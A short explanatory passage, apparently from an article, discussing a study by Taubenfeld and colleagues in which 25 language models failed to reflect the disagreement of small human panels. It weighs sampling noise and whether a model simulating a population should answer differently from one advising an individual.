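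Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the small panels. If the wider population were evenly split on a situation, ten people chosen at random would still divide eight to two, or by a wider margin, about 11 per cent of the time. A model that disagreed with such a majority would not be contradicting a real consensus. Small panels cannot explain the consistent patterns, such as the preference for harmony, because chance majorities should fall equally often on either side.

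The models also failed to reflect disagreement. When people were nearly evenly divided, all 25 models strongly favoured one course of action, and different models often favoured different ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat this as a failure of alignment because they think a model's answers should reflect the variety of human views.

Whether it is a failure depends on what the model is for. If a council uses the model to simulate a panel of evenly divided residents, about half of the simulated residents should choose each option. But someone who asks whether to confront a colleague gains nothing from a model that randomly recommends it half the time. The model would help more by explaining that people disagree about such cases and why.
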